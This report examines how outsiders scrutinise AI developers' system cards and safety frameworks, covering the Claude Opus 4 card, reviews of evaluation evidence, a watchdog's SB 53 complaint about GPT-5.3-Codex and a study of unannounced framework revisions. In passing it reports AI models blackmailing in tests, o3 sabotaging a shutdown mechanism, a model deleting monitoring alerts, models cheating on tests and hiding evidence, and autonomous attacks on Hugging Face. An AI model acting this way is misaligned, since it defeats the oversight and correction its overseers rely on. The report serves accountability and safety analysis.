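Bowman deleted his post, saying people were pulling it out of context, and added that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage". When VentureBeat asked about the backlash, an Anthropic spokesperson referred the reporter to the system card. Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety work, told Axios that such behaviour justified thorough testing and that the company had ended up in a good place with the finished model.

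Another employee, Aengus Lynch, wrote on X that blackmail occurs across all frontier models. Anthropic supported this claim in June with a longer account of the research, which Willison noted had tested 16 models. Fortune (2025) covered the results on 23 June. The follow-up helped Anthropic by embarrassing its competitors too, but it also gave outsiders more to examine than the original three paragraphs.

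The card did contain incorrect figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic corrected them on 2 September, 103 days after publication. It had already published the right ones on 5 August, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic didn't state in the changelog who noticed the mistake. Outsiders had little chance of finding it before August, since nothing public contradicted the original figures.

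### The groups of readers

Anthropic does not appear to publish view or download counts for its system cards. Willison linked directly to the card's PDF on the company's file server because he couldn't find a web page for it. Researchers have download data for company accounts, but anyone estimating the readership of system cards has to infer it from who writes about them. This misses people who read the cards but don't write about them, such as corporate customers deciding whether to buy.

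The system card's audience is probably small. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at AI2, who said the people who need this information are those like him who are trying to keep track of the technology. He called them "a minority in the world".

**Specialist reporters** tell everyone else what the cards say. They can compare a company's public claims with the text and question its executives, as Axios did at Anthropic's developer conference on launch day. They can't tell from the card whether a test was sound, and they often publish within a day. The cards are also getting longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch*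 (2026) took its headline from a part of that 244-page document about the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic had arranged for the model.

**Independent commentators** have more time and fewer space limits. Willison worked through the whole Opus 4 card in three days. He noticed that, without extra safeguards, the new model resisted 71% of prompt injections (hidden text that hijacks a model while it works), compared with 74% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With safeguards, about one attack in ten still succeeded, which he considered a failing grade by software security standards. He also objected that Anthropic mentioned an annual analysis of its carbon footprint without giving numbers. Commentators like him can catch contradictions, regressions and missing evidence, but they have to trust that reported figures such as the 71% are correct.

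**Evaluators**, the organisations that test models themselves, can check a card against the product. In the same month, OpenAI opened a website describing its safety evaluations. Within days, according to Goldman, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. But outsiders can't repeat some of Anthropic's tests on the released model, because Anthropic ran them on versions of Opus 4 from which it had removed the safety training. It did this to measure what the model could do if it never refused.

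**Rival developers** have the expertise to assess the report and can run similar tests on their own models. They also gain when a competitor looks bad and, like the public, can't see its logs.

There is less evidence about **campaign groups and officials**. Campaigners mostly compare developers' documents with their promises, as PauseAI did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the watchdog did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Officials sometimes have better sources than the system card. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, assesses nuclear and radiological risks from Anthropic's models and gives Anthropic only high-level results. Anthropic doesn't publish these, so other readers know the tests took place but have no findings to check.

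### An expert review of the evidence

Few readers have examined whether the results in these reports justify the conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) did so for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic less than three weeks after the Opus 4 launch. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, the site that later criticized xAI's framework, argued that companies publish test scores and then declare the model safe without explaining how the scores support that.

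The clearest examples came from biology. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which meant they had not yet crossed its threshold. It cited four tests of its o3 model. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was reaching its ceiling, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. These scores seem to suggest o3 might be dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought otherwise. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human results for comparison.

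Stein-Perlman found a similar gap in the Opus 4 card's chapter on hacking. Anthropic counted tests on three simulated networks among its key indicators of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" on all three than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two. Opus 4 must therefore have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous abilities.

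He also compared the card with the earlier one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic had said that the model scored too well on LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, for the test to rule out danger any longer. The Opus 4 card listed the new models as below the threshold on that test and didn't repeat the caveat. Readers without inside access can find an omission like this by patiently comparing the two public documents.

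Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, such as by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. An earlier Claude model scored 0.21 on some AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but it had previously scored 0.51 when tested by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman replied that it should explain why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

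When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still agreed that Meta's model was not dangerous, so Meta had reached a true conclusion from bad evidence. His method can expose bad reasoning like this, but it can't establish that a safety claim is false. SB 53 penalises false or misleading claims, not weakly supported ones. Stein-Perlman also admitted that he picked his examples of poor elicitation selectively, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. His article contains no replies from the companies.

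Others have reached compatible conclusions. Transformer quotes an analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic at least disclosed that it had paid Apollo and identified the version Apollo tested. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and called for more openness where reporting remains limited. More recently, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that developers overstate the reliability of alignment assessments.

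### Whether candour is punished

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its blackmail result and received a week of bad publicity for it. Goldman feared that this would lead other companies to keep quiet about their own models' disturbing behaviour. She cited Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, but both cases came before the Opus 4 card, so the backlash can't have caused them.

Later events mostly count against her prediction, at least for Anthropic. The company published the longer blackmail study within weeks, and its system cards got longer. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* reports that the Mythos card described the model leaking information, cheating on tests and hiding the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again covered alignment and added an executive summary for people who wouldn't read the full card. After the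 backlash, OpenAI kept publishing cards and xAI started to, though this doesn't show what they chose to leave out.

SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure, so the 2026 cards are weaker evidence than they seem. But Anthropic could comply with far fewer than 244 pages, so the law doesn't explain the extra detail.

Alarming results may also be good advertising. Gizmodo noted the suspicion that AI companies talk up the dangers of their models to show how powerful they are. If that is right, a blackmail story harms a developer less than it seems to, and Anthropic's willingness to publish one is weak evidence that it would publish something merely embarrassing. The accidentally omitted dataset is a better test, because the mistake doesn't make the model look powerful and Anthropic disclosed it anyway. Hardly any reporters mentioned it, so the company's most awkward admission did it almost no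 harm.

Disclosure can also spoil future tests. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment on deceptive models, and these ended up in Opus 4's training data. Early snapshots of the model began to imitate the fictional AI in them, and Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some test material, but they can also use it as an excuse to withhold more than necessary.

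### A proposal for organised scrutiny

A proposal circulating among AI safety researchers would replace occasional reviews like Stein-Perlman's with systematic ones. It predicts that system cards will get worse as developers let AI draft them before it can do so well, test earlier versions instead of the one they release, and rely more on private evidence. It also predicts that developers will be more tempted to mislead governments and the public as the risks grow.

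Under the proposal, reviewers would check each new card for conclusions that don't follow, unrealistic assumptions and explanations the developer overlooked. They would send sections to specialists, for example asking a benchmark's creators what they think of the developer's score. They would also press companies to show important transcripts and code to a trusted third party, and keep a ranked list of improvements for developers' staff. A dedicated organisation could do much of this and advise governments that need help reading a card.

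The proposal includes a warning that scrutiny hurts the more open company and encourages others to stay silent if publishing a poor card draws more hostility than publishing nothing. Reviewers should therefore praise good work and pair each criticism with a challenge to less open competitors. For instance, a critic of the missing dataset would point out that rivals haven't revealed whether they made a similar mistake, and ask them to. The rivals could still refuse to answer, as xAI did over Grok 4.

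## A watchdog's complaint under California law: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by skipping safeguards that its safety framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the case could become the first test of the law. The dispute concerns one row of a table in the framework and a note in the model's system card, both of which OpenAI had posted on its website.

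### The three texts

The table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risk at each level of dangerous capability and lists safeguards for it. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The table lists four safeguards for that level: strict security controls, protection against misuse by customers, contributions to better cyberdefence, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for instance by sabotaging research or evading the software that monitors it.

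The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI mentioned it only in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all its other risks.

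OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the safeguards it then described deal with human misuse. For misalignment, it reported a system that reviews the model's internal use after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. In a note, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" because it could suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity alone required misalignment safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

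The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require misalignment safeguards, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. It added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

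| Text | What triggers misalignment safeguards | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2025 (OpenAI) | High cybersecurity capability and large-scale internal deployment | Part of the description of the risk |
| System card, February 2026 (OpenAI) | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy | A condition |
| Midas Project's allegation, February 2026 (Nolan) | High cybersecurity capability | Not a condition, and OpenAI couldn't rule it out anyway |

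### Finding the gap from outside

An outsider could make the allegation without testing the model or talking to an employee. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. A reader could look up that level in the framework, note the four safeguards and search the system card for each. The card has long passages on misuse and a short one on security controls. On misalignment, it has only a list of work in progress and the note about ambiguity.

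This worked because OpenAI was fairly candid. Without the note and the remark about its monitoring, a reader would have found no description of misalignment safeguards, but could not have told whether the safeguards were missing or just unpublished. A developer that wants to avoid such complaints could therefore decide to disclose less.

### OpenAI's reply and its critics

A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on proxy evaluations, which are tests of related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was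 relying on proxies while it developed better methods. In the card, it named TerminalBench as one of these proxies.

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews test results and advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can reject its recommendations. The group's agreement therefore shows that OpenAI followed an internal procedure, but it is not an independent opinion on whether the conclusion was right.

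Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". He had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He said a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

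That last point is hard for OpenAI to answer, because SB 53 allowed it to rewrite the framework and publish a justification if it wanted autonomy to be a condition. OpenAI instead put its interpretation in the system card and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

### Which reading the text supports

The framework's text supports the Midas Project's position. The entry on misalignment safeguards explicitly makes large-scale internal deployment a condition, and OpenAI could have added autonomy as another if it had wanted to.

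An appendix to the framework is stronger evidence. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could therefore *meet* the requirement by showing that a model can't act alone. That claim would be nearly useless if the requirement applied only to models already known to be autonomous.

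OpenAI's reading would also make the cybersecurity entry largely redundant. A separate OpenAI table already listed a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category the company tracks, including cybersecurity.

At least one outsider had read the framework in much the same way before the dispute. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who later reviewed developers' evaluation reports, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded after the launch that the language was not ambiguous.

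OpenAI does have an argument. The risk from long-range autonomy is the only one in that row that misalignment safeguards would address, and under the framework, staff should first identify plausible ways harm could occur and then choose safeguards against them. The heading of the safeguards column also describes its contents as "guidelines". OpenAI may well have had autonomous models in mind when it wrote the row. But a reader in January 2026 had no way of knowing that OpenAI would treat long-range autonomy as a condition.

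The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, since under both, a model that truly can't act autonomously needs no further protection against misalignment. They differ in who has to prove what. Under the framework as written, OpenAI has to show with evaluations that the model lacks autonomy, while under its interpretation in the card, the duty to add protection begins only once someone finds that the model has autonomy. Because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, whichever side had to prove its case would probably fail.

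OpenAI might have done better to argue that its proxy tests and expert judgement were the showing the appendix calls for. Claiming compliance on weak evidence is easier to defend than relying on a condition that isn't in the text.

### What the public evidence leaves open

Nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and the card contains evidence both for and against it. The model succeeded in 80% of scenarios that required it to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, up from about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario it found a key in a log, used it to get into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making meaningful progress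 on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.

However, the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage test by Irregular, a security company. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. Apollo Research found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research when told to, and noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's lack of capability. But Apollo used short tasks, so its result is weak evidence about long-range autonomy.

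OpenAI had made this harder to resolve in 2025, when it moved long-range autonomy from its formally tracked capabilities to a list of research topics, some of which it could not yet measure rigorously. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected at the time that autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and belonged at the top level. Under OpenAI's interpretation in the system card, a safeguard depends on a capability for which the company has no agreed threshold, so an outsider can't show that the condition has been met.

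Other facts are private. The card only summarises OpenAI's internal report on its cyber safeguards, and outsiders can't see what the Safety Advisory Group discussed or how widely employees were using the model. OpenAI sends its summaries of the risk from internal use only to the state. There is also some doubt about the High rating. Altman stated it without qualification, but OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level and was being cautious. A lawyer could argue that a precautionary rating never triggered the framework's requirements, although OpenAI's announcement that it was activating the associated safeguards would make that argument harder to defend.

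This complaint, too, mainly alleges a broken promise rather than misreporting. The statement most likely to be misleading is that same announcement, because someone who read only the introduction would assume OpenAI had activated all the safeguards for a High rating. Gallagher contrasts it with the admission on page 29. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed its interpretation in the same document, and invoke the act's good-faith exception. That exception covers only statements, so a court could accept that OpenAI had been honest and still find that it had violated its framework.

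### The official response and the changed headline

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but that it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the allegation had led to an inquiry. Such secrecy is normal for prosecutors, but it weakens deterrence because other developers can't learn from an inquiry they don't know about. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

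Fortune revised its article on the day it appeared. It rewrote the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's denial higher and clarified that OpenAI had meant the note in the system card to explain ambiguous wording. These changes were fair to OpenAI, since nobody had established a violation. But the revised article still didn't quote the framework's entry on misalignment safeguards, so readers learned that two parties disagreed about a text without seeing it. Reporters understandably hesitate to rule on a legal question within a few days, so a developer with any arguable reading can usually get them to report that it disputes the claim instead of that it broke the law. That makes the reputational loss smaller and less certain, even when the documents support the critic's claim.

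Fortune's coverage was also inconsistent about the law. In February it described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement".

The July article also revived the complaint. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy. That is a good question about those models, but their autonomy doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and weaker model, had the same ability in February.

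A month after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which described applying mitigations for High cybersecurity capability to a general-purpose model. OpenAI said its approach built on the one it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex. Later, while preparing a still more capable model, Astra, OpenAI reported that it monitored all of the model's agentic uses for misalignment, including in training, and that an alert would trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to what the Midas Project had wanted, but the Hugging Face attack and Astra's greater abilities are more likely to have prompted it than the February complaint. In August, OpenAI also asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

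### The reward for vague promises

SB 53 makes a developer's own text the standard for judging its conduct. This helps outsiders because they only have to argue about whether the company did what it wrote, not about what good safety practice is. But the developer chooses how much to write and how precisely, and every precise sentence adds a commitment it could violate.

Gallagher's other examples show how much the wording of a promise matters. xAI had set a limit of 50% on the MASK benchmark, so its apparent breach was easy to check when Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%. xAI could not plausibly dispute the number, so it argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, which could mean that the promise led xAI to train a more honest model, or just to aim for a passing score.

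Google had promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google never defined "material increase", though most people would call more than doubling a score one.

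OpenAI's framework has the same weakness at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. A model can reach that level by developing working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston conceded in July that it was unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face qualified.

Anthropic offers the clearest sign that legal liability encourages cautious drafting. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding measures to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns against such practices, and a company's lawyers would probably call the separation prudent. But if a reader catches Anthropic breaking one of the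 detailed promises, the state may be unable to enforce it.

Precise wording doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the developer usually also decides whether its model has reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy was open to the same pressure, because the opposite judgement would have required safeguards that OpenAI had not finished building.

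Gallagher proposes that an expert body outside the companies take over drafting the technical standards, though no such body exists yet for AI. In American accounting, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator sets the rules, and no company writes the rules for its own audit. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that the act's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards.

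## Changes to safety frameworks that developers did not announce

A developer that finds a promise in its safety framework inconvenient can rewrite it. SB 53 allows this if the developer posts the new version with a justification, but the justification doesn't have to list what changed. Anyone who then checks the developer's conduct against the current text holds the developer to the looser promise, perhaps without knowing that a stricter one existed. Ratings that assess frameworks at a single moment, like SaferAI's, don't solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues, who produced those ratings, warned that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

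*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much developers leave out when they describe changes to their safety frameworks. It is a September preprint by a single researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and appears to be the first paper to quantify these omissions.

### Counting the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 in all. Only seven of the developers had issued revisions under a new version label: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Together they had made 19 such revisions. Zhu compared the old and new texts for twelve of these, tracing 710 commitments. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies showing every change to the text, for most of the revisions Zhu left out.

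A commitment here is any statement that binds a company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

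Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement post, would learn about each material change. A change is *announced* if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog, for instance, stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." A change is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the substance or direction of the change. Microsoft had promised to discuss improving its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could not tell that the reviews had become less frequent. Any other change is *silent*. OpenAI had promised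 in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify. It has two forms, depending on how one treats partial announcements:

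> strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's first revision, in April 2025, contained 42 material changes. In its changelog, OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24.

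That changelog did not mention a new footnote under which a model fine-tuned from another model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, seems to have noticed the change anyway. A day after the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that he had criticised OpenAI for dropping a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. On X, he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Other experts praised the same document for its clearer risk categories. Given Adler's background, his quick response is weak evidence of how soon an ordinary reader would have noticed the change.

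### How much developers left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and developers did not announce 118 of them at all (30%, the lenient rate). They partially announced another 134 (34%), naming a topic without saying what had changed. Counting these partial announcements as unannounced gives the strict rate of 64% (252 of 392).

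| New version | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
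| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | None | 88 | Not defined | Not defined |

The overall rates leave out xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. A changelog entry often covers a whole section of a framework, so counting each commitment in that section separately makes the entry look less complete. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

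Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it, or moving it to another document or a non-binding section. The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because the 306 exclude 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber loosened ones, by about 250 to 230. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, but the loosened share is still 70% without those cases. Every change also counts equally, so Microsoft's less frequent reviews count as much as the removal of a promise to stop training.

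Developers were also less forthcoming about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore failed to mention weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but when they did mention a weakening, they more often omitted that it was one.

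The evidence for this gap is suggestive but limited. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, according to a statistical test that assumes the changes are independent, but all the changes in one revision share a changelog. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if either direction were equally likely. Some of those comparisons include only two or four strengthenings.

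Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. Staff who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and overlook changes to individual sentences, or they may emphasize the new measures because they are prouder of them.

### Reliability of the coding

Only Zhu and language models coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis being tested, decided the disputed cases. Other versions of Claude then repeated parts of the work as a check. Of the 392 changes, 165 came from Anthropic's own framework, and the paper reports no check with another company's model.

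The Claude models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about which ones the developer had announced. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When classifying changes as announced, partially announced or silent, two models that hadn't done the first pass scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

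The overall strict rate changed little, however, falling from 67% to 64% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict figure of about two-thirds is therefore more reliable than the lenient figure of 30%, as long as one accepts the strict definition. Nobody has computed the same rate for other kinds of organizations' rules, such as banks' risk policies or hospitals' safety rules, so it isn't clear whether two-thirds is unusually high.

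### Two rewritten promises

The percentages are easier to judge beside actual text:

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Definitions "sharpened" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "delay the deployment of new models" or pause scaling | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | No mention |

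Google's sentence defines how much a model would have to speed up AI development to reach one of the company's danger thresholds. Under the earlier wording, an outsider could at least ask whether progress had doubled since 2020–2024. The later wording has neither a number nor a dated baseline. The passages Zhu reproduces also differ in a way the paper doesn't discuss. The threshold used to cover both a model that has been used to accelerate AI development and one that "can" be. Now it covers only a model that has been. Most people would take "sharpened" to mean the definitions had become more precise. Google's announcement is therefore closer to misreporting than a simple omission would be, though Google could reply that it was describing the definitions as a group.

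In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could build a model before its safeguards were ready. In 2024 it allowed itself to use interim measures instead, and Zhu found no mention of this change in an eleven-item changelog. The policy kept a narrower promise to pause training in some circumstances. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, except for periods when it has a clear lead over competitors, and this time it explained the decision at length. Futurism reported this as the end of the company's core safety commitment and quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

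The same February revision contained 27 changes that Anthropic did not mention even in general terms. For example, Anthropic deleted a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its plans for security audits into its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it wrote to satisfy SB 53, where the wording is much looser. A developer can thus disclose the change that journalists are bound to notice without announcing many smaller ones.

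### Redlines, lists, posts and silence

The strict rate was lower for announcements that itemised changes in a list (61%) than for those written as ordinary prose (70%), as one might expect if lists reveal more. But with only eight revisions, this could easily be chance. Of the 56 ways to assign the "narrative" label to three of the eight, 13% produce a gap at least as large.

Longer accounts did not identify many more of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision and left 67% of the changes unidentified on the strict measure. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words in April 2026 and left 48% unidentified, the lowest rate. Zhu found that developers that published more separate items tended to have lower rates, but the relationship is weak. Google DeepMind's April account and Microsoft's each had six items, yet Microsoft had the highest rate, 86%.

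A redline shows every edit, so its silent revision rate is zero by definition. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and had done so for five of the eight revisions on Zhu's list. To test this in practice, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full. The redline marked all five material changes, but on the strict measure the two written summaries Anthropic published with it missed two. Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two changes anywhere, so readers had to work it out from the wording. It also published no redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

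xAI is at the other extreme. Its revision of 30 June 2026 made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no changelog, post or statement about them. One of them removed the 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, which xAI had apparently exceeded with Grok Code Fast 1, and put criteria without a number in its place. SB 53 was in force by then. If these edits amount to a "material modification" under the act, xAI owed the public a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define that term, and Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

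Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such files, most of them replaced to fix typography or links. Meta's March 2025 replacement was more serious because it deleted the words "match or" from the framework's statement of scope. The framework then covered only models that exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models, not those that equal them. Both texts are labelled version 1.1, so a critic who quotes that version could be quoting either.

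### Before and after SB 53

SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes might have made their accounts more complete. In Zhu's comparison, the strict rate rose from 60% for the three revisions published before the law took effect to 67% for the five published afterwards.

This comparison can't show that the law made things worse or failed to improve them. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later of the two groups, and the law may not cover Naver. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

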